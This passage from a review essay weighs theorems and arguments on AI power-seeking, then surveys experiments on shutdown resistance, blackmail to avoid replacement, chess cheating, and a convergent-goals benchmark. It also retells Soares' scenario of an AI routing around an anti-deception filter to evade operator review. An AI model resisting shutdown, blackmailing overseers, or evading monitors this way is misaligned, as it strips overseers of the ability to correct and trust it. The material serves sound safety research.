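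The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, warns that some definitions of power make it true by definition that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary, but points out that they have consequences for behaviour. For example, an agent in a position covered by the second row will risk a bad outcome to gain the extra power if the risk is small enough.

More seriously, many choices don't fit any row. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. In position B, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with everything except one terrible outcome values A at 1 and B at 5/6, so it chooses A. An agent that cares about only one wonderful outcome values A at 1/3 and B at 1/2, so it chooses B. Which position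 a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common, so an observer needs to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

The prediction is more reliable for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser values this at least as highly as any other position. Whether it tries to gain absolute power depends on its chance of success and on what it already has. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.3 will make the attempt whenever its chance of success is above 30%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 will need a chance above 95%. Tarsney thinks the convergence result may be of little use for predicting what agents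 will do in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest can't expect anything close to absolute power.

He also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. But developers do know something about their agents' preferences, because they can try to train in the aversion. An agent with a strong enough aversion would turn down even absolute power.

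### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the theorems would not establish a catastrophic risk even if they were right about most goals. He separates three claims: power would help achieve many goals, many agents would pursue it, and many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

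The bank example works well against informal arguments that consider one goal at a time. It has less force against the theorems, where a reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples, and an optimal agent pursues whatever that function favours. The same assumption avoids Sharadin's question about what it means to promote a goal, because in these models an action promotes the agent's goals if it raises expected utility or reward. The step from seeking power to causing a catastrophe is much weaker. A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't measure how far an agent will go to avoid it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address this, but only for an agent that values humans less than what it could do with their resources. As Thorstad observes, an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned without valuing humans so little.

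Thorstad calls a related objection premise shifting. Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs to show that agents would seek to disempower humanity in the first place. Resistance to shutdown matters later in that argument, where it explains why people could not stop them. Thorstad adds that power in Turner's sense is compatible with any goal, including benefiting humanity or saving the whales. This is a fair criticism of the argument for catastrophe, but it is a weaker objection to treating shutdown resistance as a dangerous disposition, because an agent that avoids being switched off is harder to correct even if its mistake is small.

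Gallow's own analysis, as Thorstad reports it, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. This bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect its options as strongly as it can. It also doesn't clearly favour disempowering people, since doing so would leave fewer independent agents to interact with. Tarsney notes that power doesn't always come at others' expense. If everyone at a table will happily accept anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has complete power over the order. But people who want different things and won't defer to one another have to compete for at least some power.

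Southan, Ward and Semler, whom Thorstad lists among the critics of instrumental convergence, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could let its operators change its goals without making a mistake in reasoning. This would not affect the counting theorems, because they concern agents with fixed rewards.

A more serious problem for those theorems is what Thorstad calls threat durability. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it only does things like count sheep there. In the simple example, shutdown was one of four outcomes. If Dreamland has nine states where the agent could settle, it contains nine of the twelve outcomes, and three quarters of the arrangements favour entering it. By the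 reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most agents would then choose to enter.

Their defenders could accept this conclusion, but then the danger is easy to fix. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. That seems right, but it means counting states is not a good guide to what agents want. *Montezuma's Revenge* has the same problem, since the conclusion there reverses depending on whether rewards attach to actions or to results. A better argument for shutdown avoidance would start from what the goal is about. An agent that wants finished reports gets none by shutting down and none in Dreamland, so it has the same reason to avoid both. This reasoning predicts shutdown avoidance without counting states, but it applies only to goals that the agent can advance by continuing to run.

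Thorstad's last objection is that the possible permutations of an agent's values don't affect what motivates it. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will choose shutdown, even though most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad says he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that he will commit one.

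Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect that finding one without bad incentives may be hard. Thorstad is more confident that capable agents will learn to avoid grave harms. On a related point, he reports that when he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise an obvious moral objection when asked about it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do on a long task where the harmful step is less obvious and nobody asks.

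### What training would have to change

How likely training is to produce each goal matters more than how many goals favour power. Suppose training makes each ranking of outcomes that puts shutdown first a hundred times as likely as each ranking that puts something else first. With three alternatives to shutdown, the agent prefers shutdown with probability 100/103, or about 97%. With 999 alternatives, the probability falls to 100/1,099, or about 9%. If training favours shutdown over each alternative only by a fixed factor, the agent will probably prefer something else in an environment with enough alternatives.

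If the agent instead learns a general rule, such as stopping when its operators ask, the rule covers all 999 alternatives, so their number makes no difference. Thorstad assumes this kind of learning in the examples of the snake and the old lady. Krakovna and Kramar assume almost the opposite when they use equal probabilities, that training has no influence on states the agent hasn't visited. Real training presumably falls somewhere in between, and researchers can find out where only by testing trained agents in situations that differ from their training.

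The theorems therefore leave separability open. Every family of permuted goals in the simple example includes some that favour shutdown, and developers only need to find goals of that kind that are also useful. An agent that prefers shutdown to everything else would do no work, so developers need one that cares about both finishing the report and stopping when asked. The theorems count all possible goals, whether or not an agent with those goals would be good at difficult tasks, so they can't show whether the useful ones are mostly dangerous. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open whether anyone can design a highly capable machine to cure cancer without giving it an incentive to amass resources or resist modification.

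## Does competence at hard tasks bring the dangerous dispositions back?

The argument from the difficulty of an agent's task makes a stronger case for inseparability than the argument from the number of goals it might have. It holds that the abilities that make an agent good at original science or large projects also bring the dangerous dispositions back. Yudkowsky defended this view in a September 2021 written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, using driving as an analogy. A system that has learned to drive red cars well can very nearly drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that, because the two skills have almost everything in common. Yudkowsky thinks that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people also have far more in common than they appear to. All of them involve searching for actions that lead to a desired result, and a system that learns to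 do this in a general way could apply it to taking control.

Ngo expected AI systems to keep gaining competence for longer without becoming power-seeking. Human brains evolved under constant pressure to survive, in groups that rewarded power, so humans are better adapted to seeking power than to doing science. Training on mathematics or scientific data applies much less of this pressure. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), a follow-up to the debate, starts from the observation that AI systems have met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people thought they would need.

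The comparison with cars supports a conclusion about capability. Yudkowsky allows that somebody might align a system so that it refuses to drive blue cars, and says his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle. He accepts, for example, that a theorem prover might be superhuman without being much of an agent. His claim is about what developers will get first if they use methods like modern machine learning on tasks as hard as stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI. People who share his view have argued from the nature of plans, general problem-solving and coherent preferences that an agent competent at such tasks would also be disposed to use its dangerous capabilities.

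### Are most successful plans dangerous?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the task. Suppose someone picked a plan at random from all the possible plans that would achieve a very hard goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of an entire human brain), with shorter plans more likely to be picked. Bensinger expects that carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone.

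A task this hard requires knowledge and technology that could also do a great deal of damage. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and eliminate threats. Humans are both, because an agent could use our bodies, food and air as material, and we might build a rival AI. If Bensinger is right, removing a bad motive from the agent doesn't remove the danger, because a well-meaning agent that carried out the same plan would do the same harm.

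Turner, who developed many of the theorems on power-seeking, replied in January 2026 that this argument still depends on the agent. He calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence" because it is about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. It can't be used to predict what an agent will do until someone specifies how the agent chooses among those plans, and weighting them by length is one way of specifying that. An agent averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people, even if both have the same plans to choose from.

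Turner imagines standing in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. He has only a few minutes there, so he can't have both, however he thinks about it, but the hallway doesn't determine which fruit he chooses. Similarly, the world determines the safety tax, which here is how much the agent's chance of success falls if it considers only safe plans. The agent's make-up determines whether it accepts that reduction. The danger comes from the task if no safe plan exists, but if safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from the agent.

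Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve some hard goal, and that 990 of them are dangerous. An agent that picks one at random will pick a dangerous plan 99% of the time. Now give the agent a safety filter that passes every safe plan but also mistakenly passes a fraction m of the dangerous ones. The agent draws a plan at random, checks it, and returns it to the pool if the filter rejects it. It carries out the first plan that passes. The probability that this plan is dangerous is

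990m / (990m + 10)

An agent that searches more thoroughly is more likely to choose a dangerous plan. Suppose it checks each of the 1,000 plans once and carries out the one most likely to succeed among those that pass the filter. Suppose also that every dangerous plan is more likely to succeed than every safe one. The agent will then choose a dangerous plan if the filter passes even one of the 990 dangerous plans. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − m)⁹⁹⁰, where m is the chance that the filter passes any given dangerous plan.

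| Filter's error rate (m) | Chance of a dangerous plan if the agent takes the first that passes | Chance if it takes the most promising that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

These figures support Turner's point that the plans alone don't determine the outcome, since the same pool gives a 99% risk with one agent and a 1% risk with another. But the pool affects how accurate the filter has to be. If only half the plans were dangerous, an error rate of 1% would reduce the risk to about 1% for an agent that takes the first plan to pass. With 990 dangerous plans, the error rate has to be about a hundred times lower to reach the same risk. Even a perfect filter takes time, because the agent has to check 100 plans on average to find one it can use, and a developer in a hurry may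 not want to wait.

Turner does not claim that advanced AI will be safe. He grants that one might reasonably conjecture that training hard for success produces agents that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. The right-hand column of the table gives an idea of how this could happen.

One commenter on Turner's reply compared the dispute to two equal gas containers joined by an open sliding door. With 10,000 particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance that closing the door traps more than 55% of them on the left is less than one in a billion trillion. In principle, a device could beat these odds by tracking the particles and moving the door fast enough, so the result does depend on how the door is moved. But the number of possible arrangements is still a good explanation of why any ordinary attempt fails. Dangerous plans might similarly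 outnumber safe ones so heavily that the same kind of explanation covers any AI people are likely to build. The commenter took no firm view on whether they do.

This leaves open whether training is more like a person closing the door or like the device. The person pays no attention to individual particles, whereas a developer who penalises dangerous plans is at least trying to sort them. Bensinger expects current machine learning to produce systems that are closer to random samplers of plans than to very clever humans, because human restraint comes from complicated machinery in the brain that training doesn't reproduce. A safe system would need its own machinery to sample from a much narrower range of plans, some of them still powerful enough to be useful. Bensinger and Turner therefore agree that the method of selection matters, and Bensinger is pessimistic because of what he expects training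 to produce.

In the comments on Bensinger's essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Quintin Pope objected that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, doesn't sample at random from all the networks that fit the data. Someone replied that it does, but with a bias towards certain kinds of network. This description fits any training process, as someone pointed out in another comment, so a prediction of disaster needs a specific claim about the bias and how it differs from the bias in human learning. Training on human text may also make a model's biases more like ours. Bensinger partly answers this in the essay by arguing that a system can imitate humans without resembling them, just as it can model clouds well without resembling a cloud.

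Another commenter doubted that dangerous plans would dominate even Bensinger's own sample. If each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight, a plan that uses 20 more digits to include seizing a power station has about a millionth of the weight of the same plan without that step. Dangerous plans can dominate only if most of the shorter, safer versions fail. That may be true of whole-brain emulation but not of most commercial work, and nobody has a good estimate for either.

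### How a trained-out disposition could return

The filter in the example makes its mistakes at random. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) describes how a more capable agent might get past a filter systematically, through ordinary problem-solving. Soares was responding to researchers who thought developers could simply train an AI not to deceive.

He imagines an AI that is trying to build an artificial bacterium by sending instructions for experiments to a laboratory with human staff. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it has internal mechanisms that detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut it down. The AI notices that long lists of instructions lead to long delays. This happens because the operators inspect long lists and often discard them. But the AI has no memory of discarded lists, because its developers left such interruptions out of its training so that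 it wouldn't learn to avoid them. Extrapolating from the delays it does remember, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next list will block the laboratory for 200 years. It has learned to avoid accidents of that size, so it looks for a way around the delay.

Any thought about avoiding the operators' review triggers the block, so the reasoning stalls. Another part of the system, which monitors stalled reasoning, then tries a method that has worked on many other problems: restating the problem in an abstract form and solving it there. It represents the laboratory as a graph, a set of points joined by lines with numbers attached. Some of the points represent operators, and the numbers represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's output. A search of the graph finds that the AI should wait for a particular weekday and first send a dozen or so smaller requests. The block has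 never operated on graphs, so it doesn't stop the search. The AI now has a plan for evading its overseers, although no single step in its reasoning looked deceptive.

The developers could try to extend the block to graphs, but Soares thinks this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic through a network, which rely on the same kind of search. Developers can train an AI to avoid thoughts about fooling its operators with little loss of ability, but training it not to look at problems from a new angle would severely reduce its abilities.

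This kind of failure can make a very accurate filter unreliable. Suppose the filter in the earlier example misses only 0.1% of dangerous plans in their ordinary form but misses all of them in abstract form. If 2% of the plans the agent considers are abstract, the overall error rate rises to about 2.1%, and the chance that the first plan to pass is dangerous rises from 9% to about two thirds.

Soares calls his story fanciful and expects any real system to have a different gap, because any set of tools good enough for the task can combine in ways nobody foresaw. But his argument assumes a particular kind of training, in which the developers penalised deceptive outputs and left in place goals that deception would serve. The AI learned problem-solving methods that carry over to new forms of a problem, but its aversion to deception doesn't carry over. If it had learned a general concept of deception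 and cared about avoiding it, as Thorstad's imagined person cares about not stealing any kind of snake, it might have rejected the plan when it translated the solution back into instructions for the laboratory.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, raised other doubts about a draft. He thought most researchers who want honest AI plan to train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully, which goes further than penalising deception. He also asked why the AI would get around the block by translating the problem into a graph when something far more mundane might work. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalising deception might well be enough. He added that shallow training in honest reporting would similarly fail to carry over. He accepted that Xu's question about the graph was fair but did not answer it.

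Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI whose goals would not be advanced by deception, so that it could think freely about deceiving its operators and correctly decide against it. Or they could understand its reasoning well enough to notice when harmless patterns of thought began to combine toward deception, which he thinks would take far more mastery than advocates of simple penalties expect. *Deep Deceptiveness* is therefore a strong argument against suppressing a disposition while leaving its cause in place. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that competence can be separated from dangerous dispositions, because Soares accepts that an AI with the right goals would be harmless even if it could think freely about deception.

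His view also implies that removing deception will look easy in immature systems, so early success is only weak evidence against his view. Researchers could still test the mechanism by training a model against deception in ordinary language, presenting the same temptation in the form of a graph or a piece of code, and seeing whether the aversion carries over. If it carried over less well in more capable models, that would support Soares. If it carried over better, competence would be helping to keep the disposition from returning.

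### Does competence make an agent a maximiser?

Soares assumes that the AI pursues goals. Coherence arguments are meant to show that competence itself pushes an agent to pursue goals more consistently. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists these arguments among the reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to be goal-directed, since they may imply that a system that is somewhat goal-directed will become more so over time.

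The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that it currently has A. It pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, which it prefers, then $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is $3 poorer. An agent that looked ahead might refuse the first trade, so Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a stricter test. There must be a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent that breaks a proposed rule ends up paying for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

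The rules in question come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It establishes that an agent's preferences fit those of an expected-utility maximiser exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
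- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting some third option instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

If breaking any of these axioms exposed an agent to a sure loss, and competent agents avoided sure losses, competent agents would be expected-utility maximisers. The reasoning about the office agent and its automatic stop would then apply to them directly.

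Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), replies that no theorem establishes the link between sure losses and maximisation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments are about losses, but they need further assumptions, which may be false. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume it.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding $1 to either pot will make it prefer that one. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after somebody adds $1 to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates the completeness axiom.

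A money pump against this agent starts by giving it the egg. The agent can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus $1. It has no preference between the options at either step, so it might make both swaps and end up with the egg minus $1, but its preferences don't force it to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, so it won't accept the egg minus $1 and keeps the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.

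The details of the policy matter. An agent that traded only for things it strictly preferred would also escape this pump, because it would never give up the egg. But it would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it knew it could then swap the album for the egg plus $1.

Thornley's reply shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility, but an agent with incomplete preferences isn't necessarily safe. It may have no preference between the egg and the album but still prefer either one to being switched off, and so have the usual reason to disable the switch. Safety depends on which options the agent has no preference between. At least one proposal for making agents accept shutdown gives them no preference between shorter and longer runs.

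The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the coherence argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (listed on PhilPeople as a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*). Unlike Thornley, he accepts the money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. He finds no money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. The agent doesn't suffer a sure loss, because it avoids a risk in return for its penny, though the trade may look foolish.

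Bales also doubts that competent agents would avoid every sure loss. A money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Lies and threats can work just as well on an agent that satisfies all four axioms. Well-adapted institutions also have this kind of weakness. Many companies in ruthless markets decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each voter's preferences are transitive. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board made up of the three will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Eliminating every such weakness from an AI would use effort and computing power that might do more good elsewhere.

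Bales argues that even if competent agents did maximise expected utility, we could not predict their behaviour from that alone. For example, a perfect maximiser could pay to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Its preferences would seem circular, but it might value a banana most at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* similarly argues, in favour of safety, that a utility function can depend on an agent's actions and its whole trajectory, as well as on the resources it ends up with. A trading agent could value profit but prefer every trajectory in which it never lies to every one in which it does, and still satisfy all the axioms.

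Bales thinks the coherence argument still supports a modest claim, that developers and competition will tend to push AI systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that arise often or that somebody is likely to exploit. To predict danger from this tendency, a researcher would also have to know something about what the systems value.

### Results and rules

An agent that avoids the axioms would do little to change Yudkowsky's view. In the debate with Ngo, he compared such proposals to perpetual motion machines. When somebody refutes one design, the inventor produces a more complicated one, as if thermodynamics applied only to the engines in physics textbooks. Humans don't maximise expected utility either, but they get food in very different environments. He infers that something inside them is effectively searching for actions that end in food, and thinks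 human competence comes from this search, however untidy.

Ngo suggested that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as it could have paperclip-making. If developers rewarded obedience across a lot of training data, he would expect it to become about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky thought a paperclip goal would be much easier to produce. He argued that an agent pursuing a result can work out what each new situation requires, whereas reliably producing the same result by regulation would take an unmanageable number of rules. He added that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet they don't try to maximise it. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim for it.

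The comparison with regulations is a good reason to expect agents for hard tasks to search for actions that achieve results, but a weaker reason to expect them to carry out whatever they find. An agent with a safety filter also searches for successful plans, and it obeys by rejecting some of them. It can do this without a separate rule for every situation, but its concept of danger must still apply to plans unlike any it met in training, and Soares expects it to fail there.

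Ngo also hoped that limited persistence would keep early systems safe. An agent trained to run experiments for hours or days might forget what it was doing after a week or a month, much as the language model GPT-3 lost track of long texts. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He recalled a model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that went on to handle about 4,000. Since METR's estimates for the best agents have now reached about a working week, developers can't rely on agents losing track of tasks that take a few days.

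Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics, with the general ability of a "village idiot", would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo thought an AI could match Einstein at science well before it was equally good at taking over the world, because evolution had done little to adapt human brains to science.

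## Do current AI agents show these dispositions?

When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated, no AI system could do enough on its own to test their predictions. Researchers can now put agents in situations where avoiding a shutdown, lying or breaking into a computer would help them, and count how often they do it. The rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and the exact wording of the instructions.

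The same behaviour can also have different causes. An agent that keeps working after its operator tells it to stop might want to go on existing. It might care about finishing its task and treat the stop as an obstacle, as the office agent did. Or it might be confused, for instance because it mistakes the message for part of the task or an outsider's trick.

If an agent resists shutdown because it wants to survive, its developers need to remove that desire. If it resists because it is devoted to its task, they need to make stopping matter more to it than finishing. A confused agent may only need clearer instructions and a way to check who is giving them. Researchers can partly tell these causes apart by changing the situation. An agent that wants to survive should still resist after finishing its work, whereas one devoted to the task should not. A confused agent should comply once somebody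 clears up the confusion.

### A maths test with a shutdown notice

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes it, a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

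High rates are unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and, as Thorstad points out, no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task only reduced its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

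Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence of a general problem, because the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came largely from one of thirteen models, on a single task where nobody could get hurt. That is a fair point about how common the behaviour is, but a model that ignores a plain request to allow shutdown two times out of three is still a problem for its users, because operators in a hurry won't word their requests so carefully.

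Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, looked for the cause in a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, which counted anything other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. In the others, it tried things like submitting its answers early. An instruction to allow the shutdown raised compliance to 84%. In most of the remaining runs, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and that it should do so by running the command as usual. It complied in all 1,000 runs. Thorstad notes that clarifying the request eliminated the behaviour in all three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested (Gemini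 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini).

The researchers also tested whether the models wanted to survive, using two versions of the experiment. In one, the notice said that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one, while the clear instructions stayed in place. In the other, the original instructions stayed the same, but the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time in both versions. If they wanted to survive, we would expect them to resist in both.

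These results suggest that the models were strongly disposed to complete the task and had no clear order of priority for their instructions. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade's researchers similarly attribute the resistance to a drive to complete the assigned task, not to a will to survive.

This is only partly reassuring. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning like Omohundro's chess robot, which also has no basic wish to survive. Since the goal came from the user's prompt, the user can also add a limit, which an optimist would expect the model to respect. That worked for shutdown because somebody thought to mention it, but a short list of priorities may not cover every other action that would help with a task but that the operators would object to.

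### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models a stronger reason to resist and a way to do harm. Thorstad describes the version that drew attention to Anthropic's Claude 4. The model had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

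In another version, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails said that the replacement system would have the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. If the behaviour came only from pursuing a task, it should have largely disappeared, because the replacement would carry on the work. This is better evidence of self-preservation than anything in the maths test, but the models gave mixed reasons. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted the claim about the replacement, or reasoned that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of causes.

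A later attempt to reproduce the behaviour mostly failed. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeats the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could send confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to send the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused or hedged, and many of the hedges looked like refusals cut off before they finished. Both scenarios had been public since 2025, so developers may have trained the tendency out of their models, or the models may have learned to recognise these stories. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

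### How much can staged scenarios show?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Early results looked impressive, as when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who was training a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

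Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar mistakes in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that implies that models have beliefs and desires. In one popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test designed to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

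Another example is an experiment in which models played chess against a strong chess program. o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that it often cheated. But the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks if they might have been meant to confuse the opponent, and such moves could simply have been bad ones.

For the maths test, they suggest a harmless comparison in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between them, yet it faces the same kind of conflict as a model told both to solve problems and to shut down. They object to the blackmail study because its scenario ruled out other ways to achieve the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary material. The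 study shows that models can produce blackmail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

The dessert comparison is a good argument against inferring a wish to survive from the maths test. It is a less convincing reason not to worry about shutdown, because an agent that hesitates when told to stop may keep doing damage in the meantime. The complaint about controls also applies less to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who varied the instructions and the timing of the request to see what made the difference.

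### A benchmark of convergent goals

He and colleagues (2025) built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that uses 76 short scenarios rather than a single dramatic story. The scenarios cover shutdown evasion, hacking, self-replication, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. A model writes one reply to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the reply shows the convergent behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures what a model writes in response to a described situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

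The results depend heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, adding one of two short endings to each scenario. In the larger instruction-trained model, about 82% of replies showed convergent behaviour when the ending told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The rate was about 3% when the ending demanded openness and compliance with human overrides. Before instruction training, the same model's rate varied less, from 60% to 25%.

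A single rate for a model therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. The high figure is also poor evidence of a disposition, since the ending more or less asked for the behaviour. A model that follows the prompt will score badly with one ending and well with the other. Developers may find this encouraging, but Hoscilowicz points out that a malicious user can exploit the same obedience.

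*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to study whether training for success makes convergent behaviour more common. It tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model with saved versions available from different stages of training. After the model had learned from example answers, 25% of its replies showed the behaviour. The rate rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, before falling to 12% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, tested in two versions, the rate also fell, from 36% after the example answers to 22% at the end of training.

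The individual figures are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the final version, for example, runs from 5% to 20%. The replies were also hard to judge. At the peak, the main judge and a second judge agreed on only 55% of them, compared with 88% at the end. But the fall counts against the simple prediction that more training for success always produces more convergent behaviour. The result has little bearing on Yudkowsky's view, which concerns far more capable systems and tasks much harder than problems with an automatic checker.

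### Interrupting ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) take a record of an agent working on a task, cut it off at some point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model responds. This lets them test shutdown without inventing a new story for each test. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in existing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six versions of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

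The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. Without such a check, an agent that ignores a request to stop may be sensibly protecting itself against an outsider's attack.

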